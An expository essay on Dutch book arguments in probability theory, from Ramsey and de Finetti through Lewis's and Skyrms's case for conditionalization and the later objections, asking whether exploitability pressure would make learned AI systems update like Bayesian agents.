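# Whether exploitability arguments force learned systems to update like Bayesian agents

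## Beliefs as betting prices, 1926 to 1955

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together lose the agent money in every possible outcome. Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have used the idea to argue that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. They later used it to argue that a rational agent responds to new evidence by a rule called conditionalization. A Bayesian agent is one whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who updates them by conditionalization.

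More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied the argument to capable AI models that can trade. They ask whether someone who noticed that a model's degrees of belief break the laws of probability could take its money, and whether the pressure to stop losing money would make that model, or the models that replace it, Bayesian. These models are learned systems, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. A language model's answers also depend on its context, the text it receives in one session.

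People already lose money in roughly this way. On Polymarket, an online prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. The prices of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes should total $1, but often they do not. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders extracted about $40 million from such mispricing in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. The arithmetic is the same as in the philosophers' argument, although a market price pools many people's opinions and does not represent any particular person's beliefs.

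### Credence and fair price

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The Dutch book argument connects credences to money through the fair price, at which an agent would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* illustrates this with the simplest case, in which someone with credence ½ that a coin will land heads values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents.

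Price is matched to credence because a bet bought at that price has an expected value of zero. The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible gains and losses, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will occur. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain who pays $0.60 for a $1 bet on rain will either gain $0.40 or lose $0.60, so the expected value is 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.4 × $0.60 = $0. At $0.55 the same bet has an expected value of $0.05, so the agent should be glad to buy. At $0.65 the agent should be glad to sell.

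Three axioms define what it is for credences to behave as probabilities:

1. No credence is less than 0.
2. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

Credences that satisfy all three axioms are coherent. The second and third axioms together imply that an agent's credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

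### A book against one agent

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not, which add up to 1.1. A bettor offers to sell the agent two bets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it does not. The agent considers $0.60 and $0.50 fair prices for them, and buys both for $1.10.

| Outcome | Bet on rain pays | Bet on no rain pays | Agent paid | Agent's net result |
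|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $1.00 | $0 | $1.10 | −$0.10 |
| No rain | $0 | $1.00 | $1.10 | −$0.10 |

Neither purchase looks like a mistake when the agent considers it alone, because each bet has an expected value of zero by the agent's own credences. The bettor doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Hájek observes that even a bumbling bettor who knew nothing of the agent's prices could sell the same pair of bets by accident, and the agent would still lose. Raising the stakes to $1,000 a bet raises the loss to $100. If the credences had been 0.5 and 0.4, the bettor would have bought both bets from the agent for $0.90 and collected $1 whatever the weather.

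The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out similar recipes for every way of breaking the axioms. An agent with a negative price for a bet will pay someone to take it, although the bet can never cost its new owner anything. An agent that prices a bet on a tautology at $0.95 will sell the bet for that amount and then have to pay out a dollar. For the third axiom, Skyrms's *Coherence* describes a bookmaker who trades contracts that each pay a pound of gold. He values a contract on the horse Stewball and a contract on Molly at one ounce each, but values a contract that pays if either horse wins at four ounces. A customer buys the two separate contracts for two ounces, sells the bookmaker the combined one for four, and is two ounces ahead before the race starts. The separate contracts cover whatever the customer then owes on the combined one. The customer can use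 the proceeds to repeat the trade on twice the scale.

The Dutch book theorem is the general result that if an agent's fair prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book.

### Ramsey, de Finetti and the converse

The argument goes back to the English philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it almost as an aside in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability". His main objection to breaking the laws of probability was that a person's choices would then depend on how the options were presented, which he thought absurd. He added that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person. Skyrms reads the bettor as a "dramatic device" for exposing a fault that exists whether or not anyone bets. In the example above, a bet on rain and a bet on no rain together amount to a dollar, which the agent values at $1.10 as two bets and (presumably) at $1 as a banknote.

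The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea much further. In 1937 he defined a person's probability for an event as the price that person puts on a bet on it. He showed that if no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees the person a loss, the prices must satisfy the axioms of probability. On this approach, the laws of probability are conditions for avoiding a certain loss, and they need no support from long-run frequencies.

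Two 1955 papers supplied the other half, as part of a discussion of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of inductive probability, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Critics had complained that Carnap adopted the probability axioms without justifying them. John Kemeny replied in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for a set of betting rates to be fair. Sherman Lehman independently reached a similar result in *On confirmation and rational betting*, where he also reported that bookmakers themselves used the term "dutch book" for a book that loses no matter what. Nobody seems to know why it was called Dutch. Hájek mentions a story about the canny merchants of the seventeenth-century Netherlands but treats it as speculation.

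Kemeny and Lehman proved the converse theorem, that if an agent's fair prices obey the axioms, no Dutch book exists at those prices. When credences are coherent, the expected value of a finite package of bets is the sum of the expected values of the individual bets. Each bet at a fair price has an expected value of zero, so the package does too. A package that lost money in every outcome would have an expected value below zero, so no package of fairly priced bets can guarantee a loss. For example, an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 pays $1.00 for the pair of bets on rain and gets $1.00 back.

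Without the converse, the argument has what Hájek calls a "gaping loophole". If we know only that incoherent agents are open to sure losses, coherent agents may be open to them too, in which case the threat of loss is no reason to be coherent. Hájek compares this to death. Everyone who breaks the axioms will eventually die, but that is no reason to obey them, because those who obey them will die too. He adds that a somewhat weaker premise than the converse might be enough. If every incoherent agent is exposed to sure losses and at least some coherent agents are not, there is still an apparent incentive to be coherent.

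The converse depends on how one defines its terms, as several examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. If the second axiom covers only the truths of propositional logic, an agent can satisfy all three axioms, bet against "nothing is both red and green all over", and lose for certain. Kemeny and Lehman also restricted the bets they allowed, for instance to a finite number. The restrictions matter because other sets of bets can guarantee a loss for agents who satisfy all three axioms but violate some further principle, such as one about how beliefs should change.

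### A norm and a prediction

The two theorems are mathematical results about prices and the existence of certain sets of bets, and nobody in this debate seriously disputes them. Reaching a conclusion about rationality requires further premises, which Hájek lists: the agent's credences match its betting prices, an agent with bookable prices is susceptible to loss whatever happens, and an agent so susceptible is irrational. The conclusion is then a norm for how credences ought to be.

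Each of the added premises has drawn objections. Betting prices can differ from credences, as when someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home gambles at terrible odds to get it. A natural repair is to make the bets pay in units of value to the agent instead of dollars. But such units are usually defined through another theorem of Ramsey's, which already represents any agent with suitably orderly preferences as having probabilistic credences. Hájek worries that this makes the Dutch book redundant. A separate literature examines the assumption that an agent who finds each of several bets acceptable must find them acceptable together.

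The objection that matters most for machines is that a possible loss may never happen. Hájek points out that going to Venice exposes you to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which is hardly a reason to stay away. The incoherent agent may never meet a bettor who spots its mistake, and if it does it can decline to bet. It might even profit. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 is as willing to sell at its fair prices as to buy, so a confused customer could pay it $1.10 for a pair of bets on which it will owe exactly $1. This possible sure gain seems to cancel the possible sure loss. Hájek answers by considering bets the agent finds favourable as well as those it finds exactly fair. Coherent agents will also pay 90 cents for a certain dollar, so any agent can accept a sure gain, but only incoherent agents will accept a sure loss.

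That restores the asymmetry, but it doesn't show that anyone will place the bets. Ramsey's reading seems to be a better defence of the norm. On that reading, the fault is valuing one thing at two prices, even if no one ever exploits it. But this doesn't help someone who wants to conclude from the same theorem that a capable agent *will not in fact be* incoherent, because a flaw that never leads to a loss creates no pressure to remove it.

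This second conclusion is a prediction, and it is the one writers on advanced AI have drawn since 2007. Unlike the norm, it requires premises about the world. First, the system must have stable credences that guide what it does. Language models may not meet this condition. Saguillo and colleagues, who used one to search for logically linked markets, remark that the phrasing of a question can change the quality of the answer a good deal. If a model gives 0.6 for a claim in one context and 0.5 for its negation in another, it is not obvious that one agent holds both prices. Second, someone must exploit the incoherence often enough, and cause large enough losses, that the developers or the training process respond. Third, the response must make the system coherent, when it could as easily teach the system to refuse odd-looking bets.

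An agent under real pressure to avoid losses may still have reason to quote prices that differ from its beliefs. Skyrms points out that a bookmaker, depending on what he knows about his customers, may do best to post odds far from his real opinions, and occasionally to post incoherent ones. The pressure to avoid losses acts on an agent's prices, and it affects the agent's beliefs only if the two are linked.

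Prediction markets provide some evidence about how reliably exploitation follows incoherence. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket events with several mutually exclusive outcomes. In a race between A, B and C, a "No" contract on A plus a "No" contract on B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, which is exactly what a dollar plus a "Yes" on C pays. Polymarket has a tool that converts the "No" side into the "Yes" side at once, so a trader who finds the "No" contracts too cheap can take the profit immediately and reuse the money. There is no tool for the reverse direction, where the trader usually has to buy a complete set of contracts and wait for the result. In order books from April and May 2026, mispricing was concentrated on the side without the tool; on the other side it was much rarer and seemed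 to vanish faster. In a separate sample of 32,702 earlier events, traders made an estimated $1.086 million through the converter and only $32,000 by holding complete sets to the end. (The total is far below the $40 million of the earlier study, but Gebele and colleagues counted only these two ways of cashing in.)

So even among traders looking for guaranteed profits, incoherent prices survived where profiting from them was slow. Whether anything in an AI model's training exploits incoherence more efficiently is a separate empirical question.

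### Prices at one time and changes of mind

Everything so far is synchronic: it concerns beliefs and bets at a single time. A Bayesian agent must also change its credences in the right way, and for this we need conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above 0.

Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall tonight, and credence 0.4 that it will fall and rain will follow. Its credence in rain given a falling barometer should then be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

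De Finetti gave a betting argument for this ratio too. A conditional bet on rain, given a falling barometer, pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and nothing if the barometer falls and it doesn't rain. If the barometer doesn't fall, the bet is off and the buyer gets the price back. Suppose the agent prices this bet at $0.90 instead of $0.80, and a bettor sells it to the agent at that price. The bettor then buys two ordinary bets from the agent: one that pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, for $0.40, and one that pays $0.90 if the barometer doesn't fall, for $0.45. The agent has paid $0.90 and taken in $0.85. In every outcome, what it receives on the conditional bet equals what it owes on the other two, so it loses 5 cents.

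Conditionalization is the rule that when an agent learns exactly e, its new credence in A should equal its old credence in A given e. If our agent began with credence 0.6 in rain and learns only that the barometer has fallen, it should move to 0.8. The book just described does not establish this rule, because all three of its bets take place before anyone looks at the barometer. They test whether the agent's conditional and unconditional prices fit together at that moment. An agent could pass this test, see the barometer fall, and then lower its credence in rain to 0.1 and raise its credence in no rain to 0.9. Its prices would be coherent both before and after the change. Ramsey and de Finetti both endorsed conditionalization, and Ramsey called it obvious, but Skyrms found no explicit argument from coherence for it in either's work.

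## The Dutch book argument for updating, 1967 to 1984

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that Bayesians had been relying on conditionalization without an argument for it. The probability axioms govern only credences held at the same time, so Bayesians needed a further premise, that credences change by conditionalization. Hacking called this premise the dynamic assumption.

Comparing an agent's credences before and after it learns something doesn't supply the missing argument. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, describes an agent with credence 0.6 in some proposition who buys a $1 bet on it for $0.60. New evidence lowers the credence to 0.4, and the agent buys a $1 bet against the proposition, also for $0.60. It has now paid $1.20 for two bets that together return exactly $1. The agent may still have done nothing wrong. If the evidence had pointed the other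 way, it would not have bought the second bet, so a bettor who knew only what the agent knew could not have counted on the loss. A Dutch book over time requires a plan, made in advance, that makes the agent lose whatever the evidence turns out to be.

The philosopher David Lewis wrote down such a plan in a 1972 handout for a course at Princeton. He thought the argument was already well known, but the only mention he could find in print was a 1967 remark by Hilary Putnam that a person following a certain learning rule could be coherent at each moment and still have an incoherent betting strategy over time. Teller (1973) published the argument in *Conditionalization and observation*, with full credit to Lewis. Lewis's handout appeared in 1999 as *Why conditionalize?*

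### Three bets today and one tomorrow

*A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives the tidiest version of the construction. The agent with the barometer again has credence 0.5 in a fall, 0.4 in a fall followed by rain, and 0.8 in rain given a fall. Suppose its rule is to have credence 0.6 in rain if the barometer falls. That was its initial credence in rain, so in effect it ignores the barometer.

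Today the bettor sells the agent three bets at the agent's own fair prices:

- $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, for $0.40
- $0.80 if the barometer does not fall, for $0.40
- $0.20 if the barometer falls, for $0.10

The agent pays $0.90 in total. If the barometer stays up, the bettor does nothing more. If it falls, he pays the agent $0.60, its new price, for a bet that pays $1 if it rains.

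| Outcome | Today's three bets pay | Agent gets for the later bet | Agent owes on the later bet | Agent paid today | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, rain | $1.20 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $0.90 | −$0.10 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0 | $0.90 | −$0.10 |
| Barometer does not fall | $0.80 | $0 | $0 | $0.90 | −$0.10 |

The first two bets on the list add up to a conditional bet on rain, which costs $0.80 and is refunded if the barometer stays up. If the barometer falls, the agent sells the bet back for $0.60. Lewis's argument uses only these trades, so his agent loses $0.20 if the barometer falls and breaks even if it doesn't, with no chance of gain. Skyrms adds a bet that costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if the barometer falls, so the agent loses $0.10 whether or not it falls.

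The general formula follows from the same bookkeeping. Write d for the amount by which the agent's rule falls short of the conditional credence, here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The three bets cost

Pr(A and e) + Pr(A | e) × Pr(not e) + d × Pr(e) = Pr(A | e) + d × Pr(e).

If e is false, the agent gets back Pr(A | e). If e is true, the $1 bet on "A and e" cancels what the agent owes on the later bet. The agent keeps d from the third bet and the later sale price, Pr(A | e) − d, which sum to Pr(A | e). The loss is therefore d × Pr(e) in every outcome, or 0.2 × 0.5 = $0.10 in the example. If the rule instead gives a credence above Pr(A | e), the bettor reverses every purchase and sale.

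The agent's loss is multiplied by Pr(e), so mistakes about unlikely evidence cost it little. If the agent made the same error only on evidence it gave a credence of 0.001, the book would cost it two hundredths of a cent for each dollar bet on A. A bettor can raise the stakes, but only as far as the agent's funds and the market allow.

### Why a conditionalizer is safe

Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that no betting plan of this kind can guarantee a loss for an agent that has coherent credences and updates by conditionalization. The proof shows that a bettor can gain nothing by betting with such an agent tomorrow that he couldn't have gained by betting with it today.

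Suppose our agent will move its credence in rain to 0.8 if the barometer falls. A bettor plans to wait for that and then sell the agent, for $0.80, a bet that pays $1 if it rains. He can get the same result with bets made today. He sells the agent a bet that pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and buys from the agent a bet that pays $0.80 if the barometer falls. The agent's price for each is $0.40, so no money changes hands today, and the later payoffs match those of the plan. Any strategy that mixes today's bets with tomorrow's is therefore equivalent to a set of bets made today, and the converse theorem for coherent credences rules out a sure loss from any such set.

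An equation shows why 0.8 is the only safe credence in rain after a fall. Let x be the agent's credence in rain after a fall, and suppose a conditional bet costs $x. The agent has credence 0.4 that the bet will pay $1 and credence 0.5 that it will refund the $x, so the bet is worth its price only if x = 0.4 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.8. A newer proof, in *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (Pettigrew 2018), relies mainly on the general form of this equation.

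Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, takes the results of Lewis and Skyrms together to establish conditionalization as the only rule that avoids a Dutch book over time. But he confines this to the learning situation that Lewis described, and that situation is quite special. The theorem assumes that:

1. the agent has a fixed rule for responding to evidence, and the bettor knows it;
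2. the agent will learn one item from a known partition, meaning a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and gives each item a credence above 0;
3. the agent becomes certain of what it learns, and is not mistaken;
4. the agent's credences are coherent at the start.

Requiring coherence at the start weakens the argument only a little, since an incoherent agent is already open to a Dutch book before it updates. But it does mean that conditionalization doesn't correct incoherent credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 that the barometer will fall and it will rain, 0.2 that the barometer will fall and it will stay dry, and 0.5 that the barometer will fall. The first two credences should add up to 0.5, but they add up to 0.6. If the barometer falls and the agent conditionalizes by dividing each of them by 0.5, it ends up with credence 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. These add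 up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the excess has grown from 0.1 to 0.2.

### An agent with no rule

Lewis's bettor has to decide today whether to buy or sell, and the right choice depends on which way the agent will err. Suppose he sells the agent the conditional bet for $0.80, expecting its probability to end up below 0.80. The barometer falls, and the agent's probability moves to 0.95. He must pay $0.95 to buy the bet back, so the agent comes out 15 cents ahead.

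Gilbert Harman and D. Kaplan, a Princeton student, both objected that if an agent doesn't know how it will respond to an experience, a bettor can exploit it reliably only by knowing more than it does, and losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. Lewis granted this, but answered that an agent who can't tell in advance how a given experience would change its beliefs is irrational in a different way.

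Perhaps agents must have an updating rule, but the betting argument doesn't show this, as Skyrms agreed. Gallow observes that a bettor has no Dutch book against an agent disposed to pick its new credences at random. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen used the theorem against people who, as a matter of policy, give a hypothesis extra credence because it explains the evidence well. Their policy differs from conditionalization, so a bettor who knows it can make a Dutch book against them. But van Fraassen did not conclude that everyone must conditionalize. On his view, a person may respond to evidence without following any rule, and a bettor can't make a Dutch book against such a person.

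This escape covers fewer agents than it seems to, because the bettor does not need to know the agent's exact future credence. Suppose he knows only that its credence in rain after the barometer falls will be 0.7 or lower. He can sell the same three bets as before, with the last one cut to $0.10, and the agent will lose at least 5 cents in every outcome. So the escape protects only agents whose errors are unpredictable in direction. The bettor can exploit an agent that regularly underreacts to barometers as if it had a stated rule, and the same is true of a learned system with a steady bias that nobody wrote down.

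Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that an agent following any rule other than conditionalization is open to a sure loss even if the bettor has no infallible access to its credences. By contrast, Rescorla finds that van Fraassen's 1984 argument for Reflection works only against an agent whose credences the bettor can know infallibly. Reflection is the principle that your present credence in A, given that you will later have credence r in it, should be r.

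### When the possible evidence overlaps

The partition assumption is a more serious problem, because without it an agent who conditionalizes can be Dutch booked. Gallow imagines a psychology experiment in which a room contains a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. You will go in and learn about either the object's colour or its shape, but not both. A truthful friend who has already been inside tells you that you will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical. These two possible pieces of evidence overlap, because both are true of a green sphere.

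You start with credence 1/3 in each of the three objects. If you learn that the object is green, you can rule out the blue sphere, and if you learn that it is spherical, you can rule out the green cube. Either way, conditionalizing raises your credence in the green sphere to 1/2. Before you go in, a bettor who knows all this can pay you $2 for a bet that pays $6 if the object is a green sphere. When you come out, the bettor can sell the same bet back to you for $3. You lose $1 whatever the object is and whatever you learn.

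Raising your credence to 1/2 before you go in won't get you ahead of the bettor, because conditionalizing will then take you to 2/3. If you start at 2/3, it will take you to 4/5, and it will also raise any higher credence short of certainty.

Some other rules do avoid the loss. Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield recommend conditionalizing on the fact that you learned e, instead of on e itself. Suppose you think that, if the object is a green sphere, you are equally likely to learn its colour or its shape. Your credence that you will learn "green" is then 1/3 from the green cube plus 1/6 from the green sphere, or 1/2 in total. The green sphere's share of that is 1/6 ÷ 1/2 = 1/3, so on learning "green" you should leave your credence in the green sphere where it was. (The Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game show host opens a losing door, has much the same structure.)

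A defender of Lewis could reply that a rational agent always knows exactly what it has learned. "I learned only that it is green" and "I learned only that it is spherical" cannot both be true, so the possible lessons would form a partition after all. Gallow doubts that agents always have this knowledge, using a case from Timothy Williamson. You glimpse a distant clock with no markings and learn only that the hand lies within a certain range. You also know that your eyesight is too imprecise for the hand ever to be at the edge of that range. If you knew exactly which range you had learned, you could rule out its edges, and you would then have learned something narrower than we supposed.

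Gallow goes beyond the point that the theorem has limited scope and concludes that nobody can consistently hold both that we should conditionalize on whatever we learn and that a rational agent is never open to a Dutch book over time. If your friend had said that you would learn either "green" or "blue", the lessons would form a partition, and by the betting argument you would have to conditionalize on "green". Likewise, if your friend had said "cubical" or "spherical", you would have to conditionalize on "spherical". If the right response to evidence depends only on your earlier credences and on what you actually learn, you should respond in the same way in the overlapping case, where doing so loses you a dollar.

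The obvious repair is to require conditionalization only where the propositions an agent might learn form a partition. The argument then still applies to an agent using an instrument with a fixed set of readings it can reliably tell apart, but not to learning in general, where an agent may be unsure what it could have learned or whether it would have learned anything.

### Evidence short of certainty

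Lewis addressed his advice to "a severely idealized, superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence". Richard Jeffrey was more interested in ordinary people, who do run that risk. Van Fraassen and Halpern quote his example of someone who examines a piece of cloth by candlelight and ends up with credence 0.6 that it is green and 0.4 that it is blue. The person has learned something, but the glimpse has made no proposition certain, so there is nothing to conditionalize on.

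Jeffrey's rule for such cases keeps the conditional credences fixed and changes their weights. Suppose the person's new credences are 0.6 that the cloth is green and 0.4 that it is blue. If their credence that it will sell is 0.4 given green and 0.8 given blue, their new credence in a sale should be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one of the weights is 1. Jeffrey reports in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that accepting the rule disqualified him as a Bayesian by some writers' definitions.

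Skyrms found a betting argument for Jeffrey's rule too, but it needs an extra stage in which someone tells the agent the cloth's true colour after the candlelit glimpse. If the glimpse had changed the agent's credence in a sale *given* that the cloth is green, a bettor could exploit the difference between the old and new credences once the colour was known. Gallow points out that a further premise is needed to extend the argument to agents who only ever get the glimpse. The argument also assumes that every possible glimpse would shift credences over the same list of colours.

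The other extreme is evidence that had credence 0 beforehand. Standard probability theory gives probability 0 to almost every exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a star's mass. When Pr(e) is 0, the ratio Pr(A and e) / Pr(e) is undefined, and the loss formula gives no loss because it multiplies by Pr(e). Rescorla proves a Dutch book theorem and a converse for many of these cases, using Andrey Kolmogorov's more general theory of conditional probability. He assumes that credences add up over infinite lists of exclusive possibilities as well as finite ones, an assumption that de Finetti, among others, rejected.

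Lewis accepted that ordinary people should sometimes revise their beliefs without conditionalizing. His example is someone who has divided their credence between three hypotheses and "none of the above", and then notices a fourth hypothesis that is much better than the other three. They would be wise to shift some credence to it, although they have observed nothing new. Lewis's ideal subject never has to do this because he made all his conceptual discoveries in infancy.

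### Bets on an "if"

A recent challenge concerns credences in indicative conditionals. McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, consider the roll of a fair die and the sentence "if it landed on a low number (1, 2 or 3), it landed on 2". Most people would give this sentence credence 1/3. If they then learned that the die landed on an even number, they would become certain of the sentence, because 2 is the only number that is both low and even. Conditionalization forbids this change, because their initial credence in "even, and if low then 2" can't exceed 1/3, and dividing it by their initial credence of 1/2 in "even" gives at most 2/3.

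The natural answer seems vulnerable to a Dutch book. The agent buys a $25 bet on "even" for $11 and sells a $30 bet on "even, and if low then 2" for $10. If the die lands even, the agent becomes certain of "if low then 2" and buys a $30 bet on it for $25. On Lewis's accounting, the agent loses $1 in every case.

McNamara and Zhang reply that this accounting treats a plan to bet on something if e occurs as equivalent to a set of ordinary bets made today. An agent that is already certain that "if it landed even, then if it landed low it landed on 2" will not accept the equivalence. By its lights it can't lose the last bet if anyone offers it, so it sees a possible outcome in which it finishes $29 ahead. They prove that, when an agent evaluates betting plans in this way, the rule that avoids a Dutch book sets the new credence in B after learning A to

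Pr(A and (if A then B)) / Pr(A).

On most theories of conditionals, "A and (if A then B)" is as probable as "A and B" when neither A nor B contains an "if", so the formula reduces to ordinary conditionalization. The theorem therefore holds for "if"-free claims about rain, barometers and dice. Whether it also applies to credences in conditionals depends on what conditionals mean, and it isn't obvious how to settle a bet on "if low then 2" when the die shows a 5.

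### Planning to conditionalize and doing it

The bettor's scheme works against the agent's credences today combined with its rule for updating them tomorrow. Pettigrew therefore prefers a norm he calls plan conditionalization. Under this norm, an agent that knows it will learn one item from a partition should *plan* to respond to each item by conditionalizing on it. The norm does not require the agent to carry out the plan.

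Suppose the agent plans to move to a credence of 0.8 if the barometer falls. The barometer falls, but the agent has since decided that it had trusted barometers too much, and it moves to 0.6. Before the barometer fell, it had coherent credences and planned to conditionalize, so no bettor could make a Dutch book against it. A bettor who happened to sell it the conditional bet beforehand can now buy the bet back at a profit, but only by luck. Pettigrew agrees with van Fraassen that it isn't irrational to change your mind about your starting credences, so it can't be irrational to fail to conditionalize for that reason. Showing that an agent must do as it planned requires an argument for sticking to plans, which Lewis's theorem does not provide. A well-known argument for the planning norm that uses the accuracy of credences instead of bets has the same limit.

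An agent can have a plan in this sense without having thought about it. Pettigrew considers an agent that reacts to evidence in a regular way but has no credences about the evidence, perhaps because it lacks the concepts to describe it. Pr(A | e) is then undefined, and Lewis's bettor cannot begin because he has no price at which to sell a bet on e. Pettigrew's proof still covers this agent. If no way of filling in the missing credences would make its reactions agree with conditionalization, then it will accept some bets before the evidence and some after that together lose it money whatever happens.

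## Whether bets acceptable one by one must be accepted together, from 1986

Suppose Ann and Ben are two of several candidates in an election that only one person can win. An agent has credence 0.4 that Ann will win (A), 0.4 that Ben will win (B), and 0.9 that one of the two will win ("A or B"). By the third axiom the last credence should be 0.8, so a bettor can make a Dutch book against the agent. The bettor buys a $1 bet on A and a $1 bet on B from the agent for $0.40 each, and sells the agent a $1 bet on "A or B" for $0.90.

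| Winner | Agent collects on "A or B" | Agent owes on A and B | Agent's net cost at the start | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Ben | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Someone else | $0 | $0 | $0.10 | −$0.10 |

Every trade is at the agent's own fair price, but an agent that would make any one of them might not make all three. It can notice that the set costs 10 cents and can never return anything, and so turn it down.

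Dutch book arguments rule out this escape by assuming the package principle, which says that an agent who finds each of several bets acceptable must find them acceptable together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states it as a premise about prices, that an agent that ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for the pair. Hájek does not list it among his premises, but he finds it hidden in the inference that an agent is open to a sure loss if a Dutch book exists at its prices. The philosopher Henry Kyburg objected to this step in 1978. Frederic Schick pressed the objection in his 1986 paper "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps", and defenders of the argument have been answering him since.

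### The disputed equality

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, shows exactly where the disagreement lies. If V is the value that the agent puts on a bet or a set of bets, the additivity axiom needs

V(bet on A) + V(bet on B) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on "A or B").

The bets on A and B together pay exactly what the bet on "A or B" pays, so it is hard to dispute that the pair is worth the same as that single bet. Schick denies that the pair must be worth the sum of what its two bets are worth separately. His agent values the bets on A and B at 40 cents each, but values both the pair and the bet on "A or B" at 90 cents.

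This is a problem for Ramsey's reading of the argument, in which the agent's fault is valuing one thing at two prices, because Schick's agent doesn't do that. The same may be true of the earlier agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. It seemed to value a guaranteed dollar at $1.10, but it may value the bets at $0.60 and $0.50 only when it holds each one alone, and value the two together at $1.

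The objection also leads to a charge of circularity. The package principle gives the pair of bets on A and B a price of $0.40 + $0.40 = $0.80. The pair pays the same as the bet on "A or B", so that bet must also be worth $0.80, and if price measures credence, the credence in "A or B" must be 0.8. This is what the additivity axiom requires, derived without a bettor or a sure loss. Anyone who doubts that credences must add up will presumably doubt the package principle for the same reason. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, a sympathetic presentation from 1992, explicitly relies on "a plausible additivity assumption" at this point.

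The objection doesn't apply to every Dutch book. An agent who sets a negative price, or who prices a $1 bet on a tautology at $0.95, faces a sure loss on a single bet, so the argument doesn't need the package principle. De Finetti's Dutch book for conditional probability combines three simultaneous bets, so it is as vulnerable to the objection as the one for additivity.

Schick's agent can even trade one bet at a time without being led into a guaranteed loss, provided it remembers what it has bought and sold. It sells the bet on A for $0.40, then asks $0.50 for the bet on B because it values the pair at $0.90. If it then buys the bet on "A or B" for $0.90, the three trades cancel. In general, if an agent prices each trade by how much the trade changes the value it puts on its whole position, the total it has paid always equals that value. As long as its valuations stay fixed, no sequence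 of trades can then guarantee a loss unless it values some position at more than the most that position could pay.

Armendt sets aside the one-at-a-time version because, he says, the additivity axiom concerns an agent's valuations at a single moment, so a price that changes after a sale is irrelevant to it. This is a reasonable defence of the norm, but it gives less support to the prediction that capable agents will have coherent credences. Real trades happen in sequence, and this agent could keep its credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 indefinitely without being exploited.

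### Why a whole might differ from its parts

People often have good reasons to value a set of bets at something other than the sum of the bets' individual values. In Armendt's example, you have $2, the bus costs $1, and a cab, which you would much prefer, costs $6. You would risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on 6, and you would take the same bet on a 5. But you would not take both bets, because four times out of six you would lose both dollars and have to walk.

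Skyrms replies that examples like this show something about dollars, not about rational valuation. A sow and a boar may be worth more together than separately, and a quart of water mixed with a quart of alcohol doesn't make two quarts, but neither fact refutes arithmetic. He restates the bets so that they pay in utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the agent. He then defines the combination of two bets as a bet that pays the sum of their utilities in each outcome, so neither prize can change the value of the other. A critic who still thinks the combination could be worth more or less than its parts must also dispute expected utility theory.

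Some critics are willing to do that. Armendt points out that theories of utility derive additive values from axioms about preference, and that theorists chose some of those axioms to get this result. Jeffrey wrote of one axiom in his own theory, "The axiom is there because we need it". So the charge of circularity also applies to the axioms.

Armendt's own defence of the package principle is more modest. He asks what reason an agent could have for breaking it when the bets already pay in units of value. Suppose the agent values a set of bets at less than the sum of their separate values because losing several at once would be disproportionately bad. Then it should also worry about doubling the stake on a single bet, and might risk $1 to win $6 but refuse to risk $2 to win $12. The argument already assumes that credences don't vary with the size of the stake, so this is an objection to that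 assumption rather than a new objection.

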